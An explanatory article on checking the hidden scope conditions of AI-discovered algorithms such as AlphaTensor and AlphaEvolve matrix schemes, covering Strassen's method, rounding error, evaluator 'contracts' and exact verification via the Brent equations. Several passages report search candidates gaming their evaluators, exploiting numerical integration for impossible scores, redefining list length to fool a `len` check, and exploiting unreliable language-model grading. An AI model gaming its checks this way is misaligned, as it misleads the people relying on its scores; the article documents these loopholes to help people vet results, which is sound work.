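# Checking the hidden scope conditions of AI-discovered algorithms and mathematical results

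## What a search for algorithms optimises, and what it leaves out

An AI-discovered algorithm is a procedure found by computer search. Usually a machine-learning model generates candidates and a program filters them by score. Since 2022, such searches have found methods for multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications, rules for packing items into bins, faster low-level code, and record-setting constructions in combinatorics and geometry.

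People tend to summarise an AI-discovered algorithm as one number, such as a count of multiplications or a percentage of time saved. The number is usually right, but it usually comes with *scope conditions*. These are the conditions under which a result holds or is useful, such as a number system, an input range or a machine. The algorithm may work only for certain kinds of numbers, its rounding errors may be too large for the job, or moving data may take up the time it saves on arithmetic. Announcements state some of these conditions. The hidden ones are those that nobody measured during the search, and finding them starts with understanding how the search works.

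### The search loop

The loop has a generator, an evaluator and a selection step. The generator produces candidates, mostly by altering earlier ones; in recent systems it is a large language model (LLM) that rewrites code. The evaluator is a program, normally supplied by the user, that runs each candidate and returns a score. The selection step keeps the candidates with better scores and passes them to the generator for the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) introduces the idea with the problem of joining 50 points with as many lines as possible without making a triangle or a cycle of length four. Whether a graph is kept depends only on its score, which is the number of lines minus a penalty for forbidden shapes.

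*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) presented AlphaTensor, a Google DeepMind system that searched for schemes for multiplying small matrices. A *scheme* is a fixed recipe that forms sums of matrix entries, multiplies those sums in pairs, and combines the products. Coefficients had to come from a short list such as −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, and a scheme lost one point for each product. Schemes with lower *rank*, the number of products used, therefore scored higher.

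FunSearch searched over short Python functions that fit into a fixed program. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) scored each function by running it on chosen inputs. In one problem the score was the size of the set of vectors it built, and in another it was the share of surplus bins that a packing rule used. The search discarded programs that exceeded their time or memory limits or gave invalid output.

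AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) widened the search to whole files of code in any language, scored by whatever numbers the user's `evaluate` function returns. For matrix multiplication, it evolved programs that search for multiplication schemes. A program's score was the lowest rank it reached on each matrix size and the fraction of random starting points from which it reached that rank.

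None of these scores for matrix schemes includes rounding error. AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 schemes for multiplying 4×4 matrices that have the same rank and are not equivalent under symmetry. Rank alone cannot distinguish them, although they differ in how many coefficients are zero and so in how many additions they need. Fawzi and colleagues named numerical stability and energy use as metrics they had not considered.

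In AlphaEvolve's matrix work, one evolved program penalises large coefficients, and a code comment gives "stability" as the reason. The penalty steered the program's own search for schemes, but the evaluator did not score coefficient size. A program without the penalty would have scored just as high if it had reached the same ranks as often.

Adding a quantity to the score helps the search improve that quantity. When Fawzi and colleagues added measured running time to AlphaTensor's reward, they got schemes that ran faster than two levels of Strassen's method on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor and on a Google TPU. These schemes used the same number of multiplications as Strassen's method and more additions, but the extra additions did no harm because the compiler could fuse them efficiently. Schemes tuned for one chip did less well on the other, so measuring speed made the machine a new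 scope condition.

In newer uses of the loop, the score can still differ from the user's purpose. Google Cloud, which now offers AlphaEvolve to companies, accurately describes the output as "explicitly optimized against the metrics in the scoring function". In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the loop to encryption code, candidates must compile, and only top-ranked correct programs return to the database. "Correct" can only mean correct as far as the evaluator tests it, and users often do not know at the start what to test. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that steered it towards valid solutions.

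### True, accurate, worth using

Scope conditions come in three kinds, and it pays to keep them apart because different evidence settles each.

Some conditions must hold for the result to be *true*. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets, sets of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. One construction it found in three dimensions works for every prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. The construction uses (p − 1)/4, which is a whole number only for such primes. This condition is stated explicitly, but it would be easy to lose if someone quoted only the size formula. A proof or a finite exact computation settles such a condition permanently.

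Other conditions determine whether the result is accurate. A formula that is true of real numbers can still give poor answers on a computer, because computers round the numbers they store. The error depends on the precision of the arithmetic, the size of the problem and the inputs. The evidence for accuracy is a bound on the error, plus measurements of how close the error comes to that bound on typical inputs.

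The remaining conditions determine whether the result is *worth using*. Even if it is true and its errors are tolerable, it still has to beat the alternative on the problem sizes, machines and data people actually have. Evidence of this goes out of date, because a speed-up measured on a V100 depends on that GPU, the compiler used at the time and the rival code it ran against.

A search can also return false results if the evaluator only approximates the property that matters. Georgiev and colleagues observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon" when a verifier replaced a global requirement, such as a function being positive everywhere, with a discrete version. The search found candidates that passed the discrete check without meeting the global requirement.

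### Strassen's scheme

Matrix multiplication is the best example of all three kinds at once. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Each entry of the product C = AB is found by multiplying a row of A and a column of B entry by entry and adding the results. For 2×2 matrices, the top-left entry is c11 = a11·b11 + a12·b21, and computing the whole product this way takes eight multiplications and four additions.

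In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven multiplications and 18 additions or subtractions. In the numbering of Bläser (2013), in *Fast Matrix Multiplication*, the products are:

```
p1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
p2 = (a21 + a22) b11
p3 = a11 (b12 − b22)
p4 = a22 (b21 − b11)
p5 = (a11 + a12) b22
p6 = (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12)
p7 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22)

c11 = p1 + p4 − p5 + p7        c12 = p3 + p5
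c21 = p2 + p4                  c22 = p1 − p2 + p3 + p6
```

Multiplying out the four products that make up c11 shows why it works:

```
 p1 =  a11·b11 + a11·b22 + a22·b11 + a22·b22
 p4 =  a22·b21 − a22·b11
−p5 = −a11·b22 − a12·b22
 p7 =  a12·b21 + a12·b22 − a22·b21 − a22·b22
```

Ten of these twelve terms cancel in pairs, leaving a11·b11 + a12·b21, which is the correct value. The same kind of calculation confirms the other three entries.

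In every term, the factor from A stands to the left of the factor from B, and no cancellation relies on swapping them. The method's importance depends on this, because the entries a11, b11 and so on can then be matrices, for which XY and YX generally differ. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* gives the example of a matrix with 20,000 rows and columns, which can be treated as a 2×2 table of blocks with 10,000 rows and columns each. Strassen's scheme multiplies two such tables with seven block products, and each block product can use the scheme again on blocks of size 5,000.

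Suppose the matrices have n rows and columns, with n = 2^k. If n is not a power of 2, one can pad the matrices with zeros. Each halving replaces each matrix product with seven smaller ones, so after k halvings the method has used 7^k multiplications of plain numbers, while the ordinary method uses 8^k. Since k = log2 n, 7^k equals n^(log2 7), or about n^2.807, and 8^k equals n^3. For n = 1,024, the method uses 282,475,249 multiplications, a little over a quarter of the ordinary method's 1,073,741,824.

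The additions do not change the exponent, but they make the recursion less efficient than the ordinary method on small matrices. Each level needs 18 additions of half-size blocks, and Bläser shows by induction that they total 6·(7^k − 4^k), which grows at the same rate as the number of multiplications. Carried down to single numbers, the recursion takes 2,017 operations to multiply two 8×8 matrices, while the ordinary method takes 960. In *Gaussian Elimination is not Optimal*, Strassen (1969) stops the recursion while the blocks are still fairly large and multiplies those in the ordinary way. This takes fewer than 4.7·n^(log2 7) operations, compared with about 2n³ for the ordinary method alone.

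The same argument works for any scheme that never swaps factors, so rank r for m×m matrices gives an exponent of log_m r. Lowering the rank by even one therefore improves the exponent for arbitrarily large matrices, which is why rank became the quantity to optimise. The exponent leaves out the constant factor in the operation count.

### The scheme as three matrices

A search program needs the scheme as data. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *Towards automated generation of fast and accurate algorithms for recursive matrix multiplication*, use a notation due to Hopcroft and Musinski, with three coefficient matrices L, R and P. For the products above they are:

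```
       L                    R                         P
   a11 a12 a21 a22      b11 b12 b21 b22         p1 p2 p3 p4 p5 p6 p7
p1   1   0   0   1        1   0   0   1     c11  1  0  0  1 −1  0  1
p2   0   0   1   1        1   0   0   0     c12  0  0  1  0  1  0  0
p3   1   0   0   0        0   1   0  −1     c21  0  1  0  1  0  0  0
p4   0   0   0   1       −1   0   1   0     c22  1 −1  1  0  0  1  0
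p5   1   1   0   0        0   0   0   1
p6  −1   0   1   0        1   1   0   0
p7   0   1   0  −1        0   0   1   1
```

Row p5 of L reads a11 + a12 and row p5 of R reads b22, which together give the fifth product. Row c12 of P adds p3 and p5. If vec(A) means the entries of A written out row by row as one column, and ⊙ means multiplying two columns entry by entry, the whole algorithm is one line:

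```
vec(C) = P · ( (L · vec(A)) ⊙ (R · vec(B)) )
```

A checker can read much of what they need from these tables. The rank is the number of rows in L. A row with t non-zero entries takes t − 1 additions, which gives 5 for L, 5 for R and 8 for P, adding up to the 18 mentioned earlier. The sizes of the coefficients affect the rounding error, and any fractions among them restrict the number systems in which the scheme is defined.

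### Number systems, rounding and memory

A *ring* is a number system with addition, subtraction and multiplication. Division may not always be possible, and the order of the factors may affect the product. The integers form a ring, although 1 divided by 2 is not an integer. The real numbers, the complex numbers and the square matrices of a given size also form rings. Arithmetic modulo 2 is a very small ring, with only the numbers 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0.

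The *characteristic* of a ring is the number of times 1 must be added to itself to give 0, or 0 if that never happens. Arithmetic modulo 2 has characteristic 2, and the integers have characteristic 0. An identity can hold in one and fail in the other. For example, (x + y)² = x² + y² is true modulo 2, because the missing term 2xy is zero there, but it fails over the integers, where x = y = 1 gives 4 on the left and 2 on the right. A search that runs modulo 2 can therefore return a scheme that is correct modulo 2 but wrong for ordinary numbers.

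A scheme that works in standard arithmetic can fail modulo 2 if it has fractional coefficients. A coefficient of ½ requires a number that gives 1 when doubled, but modulo 2, doubling anything gives 0. Strassen's coefficients are all 0, 1 or −1, which exist in every ring, and Fawzi and colleagues note that any scheme with integer coefficients found in standard arithmetic carries over to every ring. Novikov and colleagues, however, rounded AlphaEvolve's coefficients to the nearest integer or half-integer before checking them, and the rank score is the same with or without halves. The recent records for 4×4 matrices also differ in the arithmetic they require. AlphaTensor's 47 products work modulo 2, while AlphaEvolve's 48 came with complex coefficients. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) converts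 AlphaEvolve's scheme into a rational one.

Some useful number systems are not rings. In shortest-route calculations, for example, taking the smaller of two numbers replaces addition. Nothing undoes that operation, so there is no subtraction. Strassen's method needs subtraction to cancel terms, so it fails here, though the ordinary method of multiplying matrices still works.

Computers mostly work with *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Suppose a machine keeps three digits, and let a11 = 1, a12 = 0, b12 = 1 and b22 = 10,000. The true value of c12 is 1·1 + 0·10,000 = 1, and the ordinary method gets it exactly. Strassen's scheme first computes b12 − b22 = −9,999, which the machine rounds to −10,000. So p3 = −10,000 and p5 = 10,000, and their sum is 0 instead of 1, even though the identity c12 = p3 + p5 is true in exact arithmetic.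 Standard double precision, which keeps roughly 16 digits, gives the same wrong answer once b22 reaches 10^17.

An error of 1 is tiny next to the largest entry in the input, and the usual guarantees for fast methods bound the error relative to the largest entries of A and B. Such a bound is of little use to someone who cares about the small entries. Dumas and colleagues state that practicable fast methods have larger numerical errors than the ordinary method, even when they are stable. How much larger depends mainly on the scheme's growth factor, which multiplies the error bound at each level of recursion.

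A simple model of a computer has a small, fast memory, where arithmetic happens, and a large, slow one, which stores the data. *Memory traffic* is the amount of data moved between the two. Suppose the fast memory holds 30,000 numbers, enough for three 100×100 matrices. Adding two such matrices moves 30,000 numbers (two matrices in, one out) and performs 10,000 additions. Multiplying them in the ordinary way moves the same 30,000 numbers but performs 1,990,000 operations, about 200 times as much arithmetic per number moved. Strassen's scheme saves one block multiplication in eight but adds 14 block additions. These additions keep the processor waiting for data, and a count of arithmetic operations alone leaves out that waiting time.

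### The order of the checks

Someone vetting a result should check exact truth first, then accuracy, then cost, then fit to real inputs.

Checking that the identity is true comes first, partly because it takes little computation. For a scheme with known coefficients, a computer can test the identity exactly, and a failure shows up as a term that does not cancel. The later checks also depend on this one. For example, an error bound measures how far rounding pushes the computed answer from the exact one, which means little if the scheme would be wrong even without rounding.

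It makes sense to check a scheme's accuracy before its speed, even though timing a program is much easier than bounding its errors. The usual way to fix an inaccurate scheme is to replace it with an equivalent one that has the same rank but different coefficients, which changes the number of additions. Dumas and colleagues found that their more accurate variants sometimes need slightly more operations. Anyone who measures speed first may therefore have to repeat the measurement on the replacement.

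Tests on real inputs come last because they don't separate the different kinds of failure. If a new routine gives a strange result in a live workload, the cause could be a false identity, rounding, or data unlike anything in the earlier tests, and only someone who has already ruled out the first two can tell which. Tests on real inputs also tend to take the most work to set up.

The steps come in the same order for other kinds of result, though some don't apply. A machine-proved theorem has no rounding error or running time, so nearly all the work is in checking whether the statement the computer verified is the one people are quoting. With a packing rule from FunSearch, it is easy to check that any packing it produces is valid, so the work is mostly in checking whether future items will resemble the ones the rule was scored on.

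## Reading the scoring program to list the untested conditions

Before running any checks, someone vetting a result needs to know which conditions the search already covered. They can find out by reading the evaluator, which is often short. Novikov and colleagues describe their evaluators for mathematical problems as typically very simple. The first task is to use the program to write a list of the conditions under which the score is meaningful.

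### Writing the contract

Seven conditions cover most cases: the input domain, the sizes, the number format, the tolerance, the operations counted, the hardware and the baseline. Each condition gets one of three labels. It is *fixed* if every evaluation used the same value, *sampled* if the evaluator tried some values out of many, and *unexamined* if changing it would have left every score the same.

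The quickest way to fill in the list is to trace backwards from the numbers the evaluator returns. Anything that doesn't feed into one of those numbers had no effect on selection. Constants found along the way, such as a time limit or a rounding tolerance, are fixed conditions. Conditions that the program loops over, such as test inputs or random seeds, are sampled.

Some conditions look tested when they aren't. Users may ask for a property in the language model's instructions, but this only influences which candidates the model proposes, and a candidate without the property can still score highest. AlphaEvolve also lets users have a language model grade qualities that are hard to compute, such as simplicity, and add the grade to the scores. The contract should record this grade as a model's opinion. Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable queries to cheap language models among the loopholes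 their searches exploited.

### The contract for AlphaEvolve's matrix search

The matrix search had two scores, the lowest rank and the share of random seeds that reached it. Working backwards from them gives this contract:

| Entry | What the search did | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Input domain | Tested the identity on coefficients, which covers all complex matrices | fixed |
| Other number systems | Nothing | unexamined |
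| Sizes | 54 target sizes, mostly with dimensions from 2 to 5 | fixed |
| Starting points | Ran each program from several random seeds | sampled |
| Number format of coefficients | Rounded to integers or half-integers, with complex values allowed | fixed |
| Tolerance | None after rounding | fixed |
| Multiplications | Counted, with a complex one counting once | fixed |
| Additions | Nothing | unexamined |
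| Coefficient size | Nothing in the score | unexamined |
| Rounding error in use | Nothing | unexamined |
| Data movement, running time, hardware | Nothing | unexamined |
| Baseline | Lowest published rank | fixed |

Of the conditions listed, the input domain has the strongest support. The evaluator checks the scheme's coefficients instead of multiplying sample matrices. If the coefficients satisfy the identity exactly, the scheme is correct for all complex matrices.

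The tolerance entry is easy to misread. Novikov and colleagues round the coefficients to "avoid any potential numerical error", by which they mean error in the coefficients themselves. A gradient-based search might return 0.4998 where the scheme needs ½, and rounding corrects that. They are not referring to the errors that build up when a computer later uses the scheme on floating-point matrices.

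Rounding also limited what the search could find. AlphaEvolve matched the best known rank for 38 of the 54 sizes, beat it for 14 and fell short of it for two. One of those two is the product of a 4×4 and a 4×9 matrix, for which AlphaEvolve found a scheme with 108 multiplications, while the record, a 2022 scheme by A. V. Smirnov, uses 104. In the title of his paper, Smirnov asks whether the scheme is "irreducibly irrational". If it is, AlphaEvolve could not have found it, because the search rounds everything to integers and half-integers.

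The range of sizes is limited partly by memory. When Novikov and colleagues ran the evolved programs on sizes beyond 5×5 with 1,000 random seeds, evaluators with a single GPU often ran out of memory. The lack of a record for a larger size is therefore weak evidence that no better algorithm exists.

Coefficient size comes closest to being partly covered, because one evolved program penalizes large coefficients. But that program takes the penalty's weight from a range of 0 to 0.01, so in some runs the penalty is close to zero. Rounding coefficients to multiples of 0.5 doesn't limit their size either, since it allows 40 as well as 1.

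The multiplication count does not distinguish real multiplications from complex ones. For three sizes, including 4×4, AlphaEvolve's schemes use complex multiplications. A computer generally needs at least three real multiplications to do one complex multiplication, so for real matrices, the 48 multiplications in AlphaEvolve's original 4×4 scheme are not directly comparable with the 49 in two levels of Strassen's method, which are all real.

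Finally, baselines go out of date. For the product of a 4×5 and a 5×6 matrix, AlphaEvolve lowered the published record from 93 multiplications to 90, and Novikov and colleagues note that concurrent work had also reached 90. Their baseline for 4×4 matrices also excludes methods that use fewer than 49 multiplications but cannot be applied recursively.

### When the evaluator tests something slightly different

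A condition can appear in the contract and still be weaker than it looks, if the evaluator tests only an approximation of it.

Georgiev and colleagues observed the clearest case of cheating in the first problem they tried. It concerns the overlap between a function and a copy of itself shifted by between 0 and 1. The aim is to make the smallest such overlap as large as possible relative to the square of the function's total size. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function and scored it by numerical integration, which estimates an area from the function's values at finitely many points. The search always ended with a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got impossibly high scores. A published proof had already shown that the true value is at most 0.411, so any higher score had to be an evaluator error. Where such a proven limit exists, checking the score against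 it takes very little work.

If they tried the problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions with fixed step sizes, which had worked on similar problems. This is a good remedy because it removes the approximation. The integral of a step function is a finite sum, and the overlap changes linearly between shifts that are whole multiples of the step width, so its minimum lies at one of finitely many shifts, which a computer can check.

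Sampling can also bias scores in the candidate's favour. In another problem, the aim was to find polynomials with coefficients of 1 and −1 whose absolute value varies as little as possible on the complex unit circle. The evaluator computed the smallest or largest absolute value on a mesh of points. A mesh can miss the true extremes, making the reported minimum too high or the reported maximum too low, and both errors improve the score. Georgiev and colleagues used a coarse mesh during the search for speed and checked the finished constructions on finer ones. The finer checks make a large error less likely but don't prove a bound.

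Numerical tolerance raises the same issue. The kissing number is the largest number of unit spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. The evaluator placed spheres around the centre and added up the overlaps, so a total of exactly zero would mean a valid arrangement. Floating-point arithmetic often can't reach zero, so Georgiev and colleagues accepted totals below about 10^−20 and then used a mathematical argument to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. Novikov and colleagues give that argument as a short lemma for the record in 11 dimensions, which rose from 592 spheres to 593. The lemma requires 593 non-zero points whose smallest distance from each other is at least their greatest distance from the origin. AlphaEvolve's points have integer coordinates, so their squared distances are integers and a computer can compare them without a tolerance.

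Their results on spherical designs stop short of a proof. A spherical design is a finite set of points on a sphere over which every polynomial up to a given degree has the same average as over the whole sphere. The evaluator computed an error that is zero exactly when the points form a design, and accepted any set with an error below 10^−8. AlphaEvolve found several sets that improve on the literature by this standard, such as 198 points for degree 19. Georgiev and colleagues call these sets high-precision candidates and leave to future work the proof that a true design lies nearby, so a contract should also list them as candidates.

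The evaluator's tolerance can even end up in the answer. AlphaEvolve was also tested on the puzzle of how far a stack of n blocks can lean over the edge of a table. The known limit is ½(1 + ½ + … + 1/n) block widths. AlphaEvolve found the formula, but its program subtracts twice the evaluator's tolerance constant from every position so that the stack passes the stability test. The constant is harmless here and visible in the code. If a construction were given as a long list of decimals, it would be much harder to tell which digits come from the problem and which from the evaluator.

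For some problems, Georgiev and colleagues changed the arithmetic used by the verifier. For an inequality about functions and their Fourier transforms, they tried a fast, "leaky" floating-point verifier and a slower one that used exact fractions. A related bound on sphere packing needed extended precision and exact fractions from the start.

Sometimes a surprising score comes from a mistake in the human analysis, not a loophole. In a problem about the roots of a polynomial and of its derivative, the authors thought they knew which constants made an inequality true and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm it by finding polynomials that ruled out all the others. It ruled out fewer than they expected. The polynomials it used showed that the authors' reasoning had relied on cases that break one of the problem's conditions, that the roots add up to zero. Another mathematician, Tang, has since proved the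 two corrected inequalities they proposed.

### Conditions that surface only in use

Users rarely write the final evaluator on the first attempt. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes a study in which researchers at Google DeepMind first spent nine months developing an interface for AlphaEvolve with in-house experts, the group that needed many months to discover the hidden constraints. The researchers then gave the interface to 11 outside mathematicians for three months. The mathematicians were faculty and senior researchers at universities in the United States and Europe, and some rarely wrote code. Each had a 45-minute introduction and then worked on problems of their own choice, and together they created more than 2,300 experiments. The researchers interviewed them after three to four weeks and analysed system logs and messages from a shared discussion channel.

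People usually noticed missing conditions when a run stalled or did suspiciously well. One participant wanted to slice every edge of a figure with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts through a high-dimensional space) as possible. Counting hyperplanes guided the search too little, because most changes to a candidate left the count the same. The participant suggested giving credit for slicing most of the edges, but warned that a 99% solution is very different from a complete one. A member of the AlphaEvolve team proposed a high penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could move through incomplete solutions and still favour complete ones.

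Another participant found that a candidate had defined a new list type and redefined its length. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but an evaluator that calls `len` on such an object gets whatever number the candidate's code returns. Copying the output into plain lists of numbers before scoring would close this loophole, and a contract should note whether the evaluator does this.

The interface included a critique agent, a language model that scanned each setup for known loopholes before launch. Participants found it helpful, but new loopholes still appeared during runs. Participants often launched a short exploratory experiment, watched it, and restarted with a modified version before committing to a run of several days.

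The evidence is qualitative and covers one system and one field, and the authors work for the company that built the system. They acknowledge limited evidence for how well their diagnostic aids work. The participants had no strict limits on computing, so a group with a small budget might find fewer of the loopholes in its evaluator before publishing. Someone vetting a result should ask for the earlier versions of the evaluator as well as the last one, because the differences between them show which loopholes have already been found. The contract should describe the version that produced the result.

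### Stating the assumptions in a proof

A contract drawn from an evaluator lists what the search tested, but it doesn't show which claims depend on which conditions. Sadalski, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoAssumption*, start from the algorithm instead. They have a language model write published algorithms as proofs, so that the assumptions each proof needs are stated explicitly. They did this for 89 algorithms that make large language models more efficient to run. Of these, 44 discard part of a model's stored record of earlier text (KV-cache eviction), 26 speed up text generation by drafting several tokens ahead (speculative decoding), and 19 set some of a model's weights to zero (pruning).

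Each proof is a graph of assumptions, definitions and theorems, with links showing which statements rely on which. It ends in a problem statement, also called a contract. The definitions describe what the code computes, and a coverage test checks that every line of the program's logic corresponds to a statement in the proof. The proof counts only if Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, accepts it with no gaps.

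Speculative sampling shows what reading the scoring program adds. A language model normally runs once for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. In speculative sampling, a small drafter model proposes several tokens and the large target model scores them all in one run. If the drafter gives token x probability q(x) and the target gives it p(x), the algorithm accepts a drafted x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). After a rejection, it draws a replacement x with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

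Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with target probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and drafter probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The drafter proposes the first token with probability 0.8 and the algorithm accepts it with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so the algorithm outputs the first token with probability 0.6. When it rejects the first token, which happens with probability 0.2, it outputs the second token instead. It also accepts the second token whenever the drafter proposes it, which adds another 0.2. The output probabilities are therefore 0.6 and 0.4, the same as the target's.

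The first theorem in the proof graph states this result in general. It assumes that both models use the same finite vocabulary, because p(x)/q(x) would make no sense for a token that only one of them has. The second theorem gives the expected number of tokens per run of the target. In the simplest case, where each drafted token passes independently with probability α and the draft has γ tokens, that number is 1 + α + … + α^γ, or about 3.4 for α = 0.8 and γ = 4.

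Unlike the first theorem, that sum depends on a fixed draft length. SVIP, a later method, instead uses a measure of uncertainty to decide when to stop drafting. Only the cost claim in its proof graph depends on the fixed length, so someone vetting SVIP has to redo the cost analysis but can keep the argument that its output is exact.

Sadalski and colleagues also use the graphs to search for new algorithms. Their program changes one assumption, re-proves only what depends on it, and benchmarks the variant if the proof passes. One variant of SVIP extends a draft with text copied from the prompt. The proof of exactness still holds for this variant. At batch size 1 in the deterministic setting, it speeds up generation by a factor of 1.46, compared with 1.37 for SVIP, but at batch size 32 it takes 11.7% longer per token than SVIP. The proof applies to every batch size but does not cover speed,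 so only measurement could reveal that the speed advantage depends on batch size.

The proofs also established that eight published speculative decoders produce exact output, including five for which this had been claimed but not proved.

Sadalski and colleagues name three limits. Lean checks the proof against the formal problem statement, so a person still has to confirm that the statement matches what researchers in the field mean, as with other machine-proved theorems. A proof can cover only what mathematics can represent, which includes memory use and output probabilities but not the quality of a model's answers. The list of assumptions also isn't unique, because it depends on how the language model divides the algorithm, and some assumptions, such as how the GPU is structured, may stay implicit. The team has not measured how much the list would change if it repeated the exercise. An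 algorithm may therefore need an assumption that is missing from the graph.

### Scoring a condition or checking it afterwards

Once you find an untested condition in the contract, you can either add it to the score and search again, or test the finished result for it. Adding it to the score makes the search optimize for it, as AlphaTensor's search did when its score included measured running times. Novikov and colleagues also found that scoring several metrics often improved results even on the one they cared about, perhaps because the search then kept a wider variety of programs.

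Scoring a condition requires a test that is practical to run on every candidate and preferably gives partial credit. The search then optimizes for that test and may exploit any loophole in it, so a good score is no longer independent evidence that the condition holds.

A check after the search runs on only a few finalists, so it can be slow and exact. When AlphaEvolve sped up attention code, a core part of language models, by 32%, the evaluator compared each change with the original code on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. This second step matters because generated GPU code can pass random tests and still be wrong. In another task, Novikov and colleagues searched for a way to divide large matrix products into blocks, using half of the input shapes they had collected. They used the other half to test whether the result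 generalised.

A check run after the search can only reject candidates, so if every finalist fails, the computing time is wasted. Matrix schemes are an exception because an equivalent scheme may be able to replace an inaccurate one, so it is reasonable to leave the full error analysis until after the search. Coefficient size takes little computation and could be included in the score.

Many of the successful cases, including the kissing-number search, use a loose graded test during the search and an exact one at the end. An exact check can also come earlier with little loss in score. Sadalski and colleagues required a proof before each benchmark run, and after ten candidates their program averaged 79.3 points on a KV-cache test, against 79.7 for OpenEvolve, an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve that has no such requirement. This comparison rests on three repeats and 200 questions,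 so the true loss could be somewhat larger.

If a result fails on held-out inputs and the user adjusts the evaluator and tries again, those inputs have started to influence the search. After enough rounds, passing on them is weak evidence that the result holds for other inputs, and the user needs new inputs that haven't influenced any earlier decision. An exact proof doesn't have this problem, however many failed attempts came before it.

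## Checking the identity exactly and finding the number systems where it holds

In the contract for AlphaEvolve's matrix search, every number system except the complex numbers is labeled "unexamined". The way to fill that gap is to confirm the identity in exact arithmetic, then use the coefficients to work out which other number systems it holds in. For a small scheme, a computer does the first step in seconds. The second step needs more care, and published descriptions of the 4×4 records have sometimes been slightly wrong about it.

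### The Brent equations

Suppose someone hands over a scheme as the three tables L, R and P. Expanding its output c_pq gives a sum of terms a_ij·b_kl, each with some coefficient. In the true product, that coefficient is 1 if the term belongs to row p of A times column q of B, and 0 if it doesn't. Requiring this for every combination of entries gives the *Brent equations*, named after the mathematician Richard Brent:

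```
sum over t of  L[t, a_ij] · R[t, b_kl] · P[c_pq, t]
       =  1   if i = p, j = k and l = q
       =  0   otherwise
```

For example, the term a22·b11 should not appear in c11. In Strassen's scheme, p1 contributes 1·1·1 to its coefficient, p4 contributes 1·(−1)·1, and the other products contribute nothing, so the coefficient is 0.

The tables encode a correct scheme over a ring exactly when they satisfy all of these equations in that ring (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026, *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*). For 4×4 matrices there are 16³ = 4,096 equations, one for each way to choose an entry from each of A, B and C. The right-hand side is 1 in 64 of them and 0 in the rest. A scheme with 48 products has 3·16·48 = 2,304 coefficients, fewer than the number of equations, which is part of the reason such schemes are hard to find. Checking one is easy, because the left-hand side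 of each equation is a sum of 48 known terms, for a total of fewer than 200,000.

### Why the arithmetic must be exact

Testing a scheme on matrices of random decimals is unreliable because of rounding. The result will differ slightly from the ordinary product even if the scheme is correct, so the tester has to choose a tolerance. But the rounding error of a correct scheme can be larger than the error of an incorrect one, and in that case any tolerance will either reject the correct scheme or accept the incorrect one.

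Random tests are much more reliable in exact arithmetic. If the entries are random integers modulo a large prime p, a scheme that is wrong modulo p passes one test with probability at most 2/p. For 4×4 matrices, checking all 4,096 equations takes so little computation that there is little reason to rely on random tests.

Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, which poses the search for a scheme with 47 products as an open problem for AI systems, has a good rule for accepting submissions. The checker rejects every floating-point number, so "0.5" has to be written as "1/2". It accepts irrational and complex coefficients if a polynomial defines them. The submission includes a polynomial f(t) with rational coefficients and gives each of the scheme's coefficients in terms of t, and the checker simplifies everything using f(t) = 0. With f(t) = t² + 1, for instance, t behaves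 exactly like i, the square root of −1.

Outsiders can do this kind of check too. A week after AlphaEvolve was announced, Xu (2025) reported one in *AlphaEvolve Matmul Verification*, a thread on the Lean community's chat forum. Xu expanded the 48-product formula with sympy, a symbolic algebra program, and the simplified result matched the ordinary matrix product. Xu also tried to prove the identity in Lean but got stuck, because Lean's routine for simplifying polynomials didn't seem to use the fact that i² = −1. This limitation of the routine is not evidence against the scheme.

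Another participant in the thread had an extension that did handle i, but only in expressions without variables. The Brent equations have no variables here, because the matrix entries have dropped out and only known coefficients remain. They would probably have been easier to verify formally than the 16 large polynomials that Xu was trying to simplify.

### Schemes that only come close

Some approximate solutions have no exact solution nearby. The effect already appears in a much smaller calculation than matrix multiplication. Suppose the aim is to compute both a0·b0 and a0·b1 + a1·b0. Doing this exactly takes three multiplications, but two are enough to get as close as one likes. Choose a small number ε and compute:

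```
q1 = a0·b0
q2 = (a0 + ε·a1)(b0 + ε·b1)

(q2 − q1)/ε  =  a0·b1 + a1·b0 + ε·a1·b1
```

The unwanted term ε·a1·b1 shrinks with ε. The *border rank* of a calculation is the smallest number of products that can approximate it arbitrarily well. This calculation has border rank 2, although its rank is 3.

The coefficient 1/ε grows as the unwanted term shrinks, which limits the accuracy in floating-point arithmetic. In double precision, with inputs near 1, q1 and q2 each carry a rounding error of about 10^−16, and dividing by ε magnifies it. At ε = 10^−8, the magnified rounding error and the unwanted term are both around 10^−8. A smaller ε increases the rounding error and a larger one increases the unwanted term, so the method gives at most about eight correct digits. It would still pass a random test with a tolerance of 10^−6.

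*Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (Perminov, 2026) describes a least-squares approach that minimises the total error in the Brent equations and then rounds the coefficients. A program that searches this way can head towards a border-rank solution. The total error then keeps falling without reaching zero while the largest coefficients keep growing, so the coefficients never settle near values they could be rounded to.

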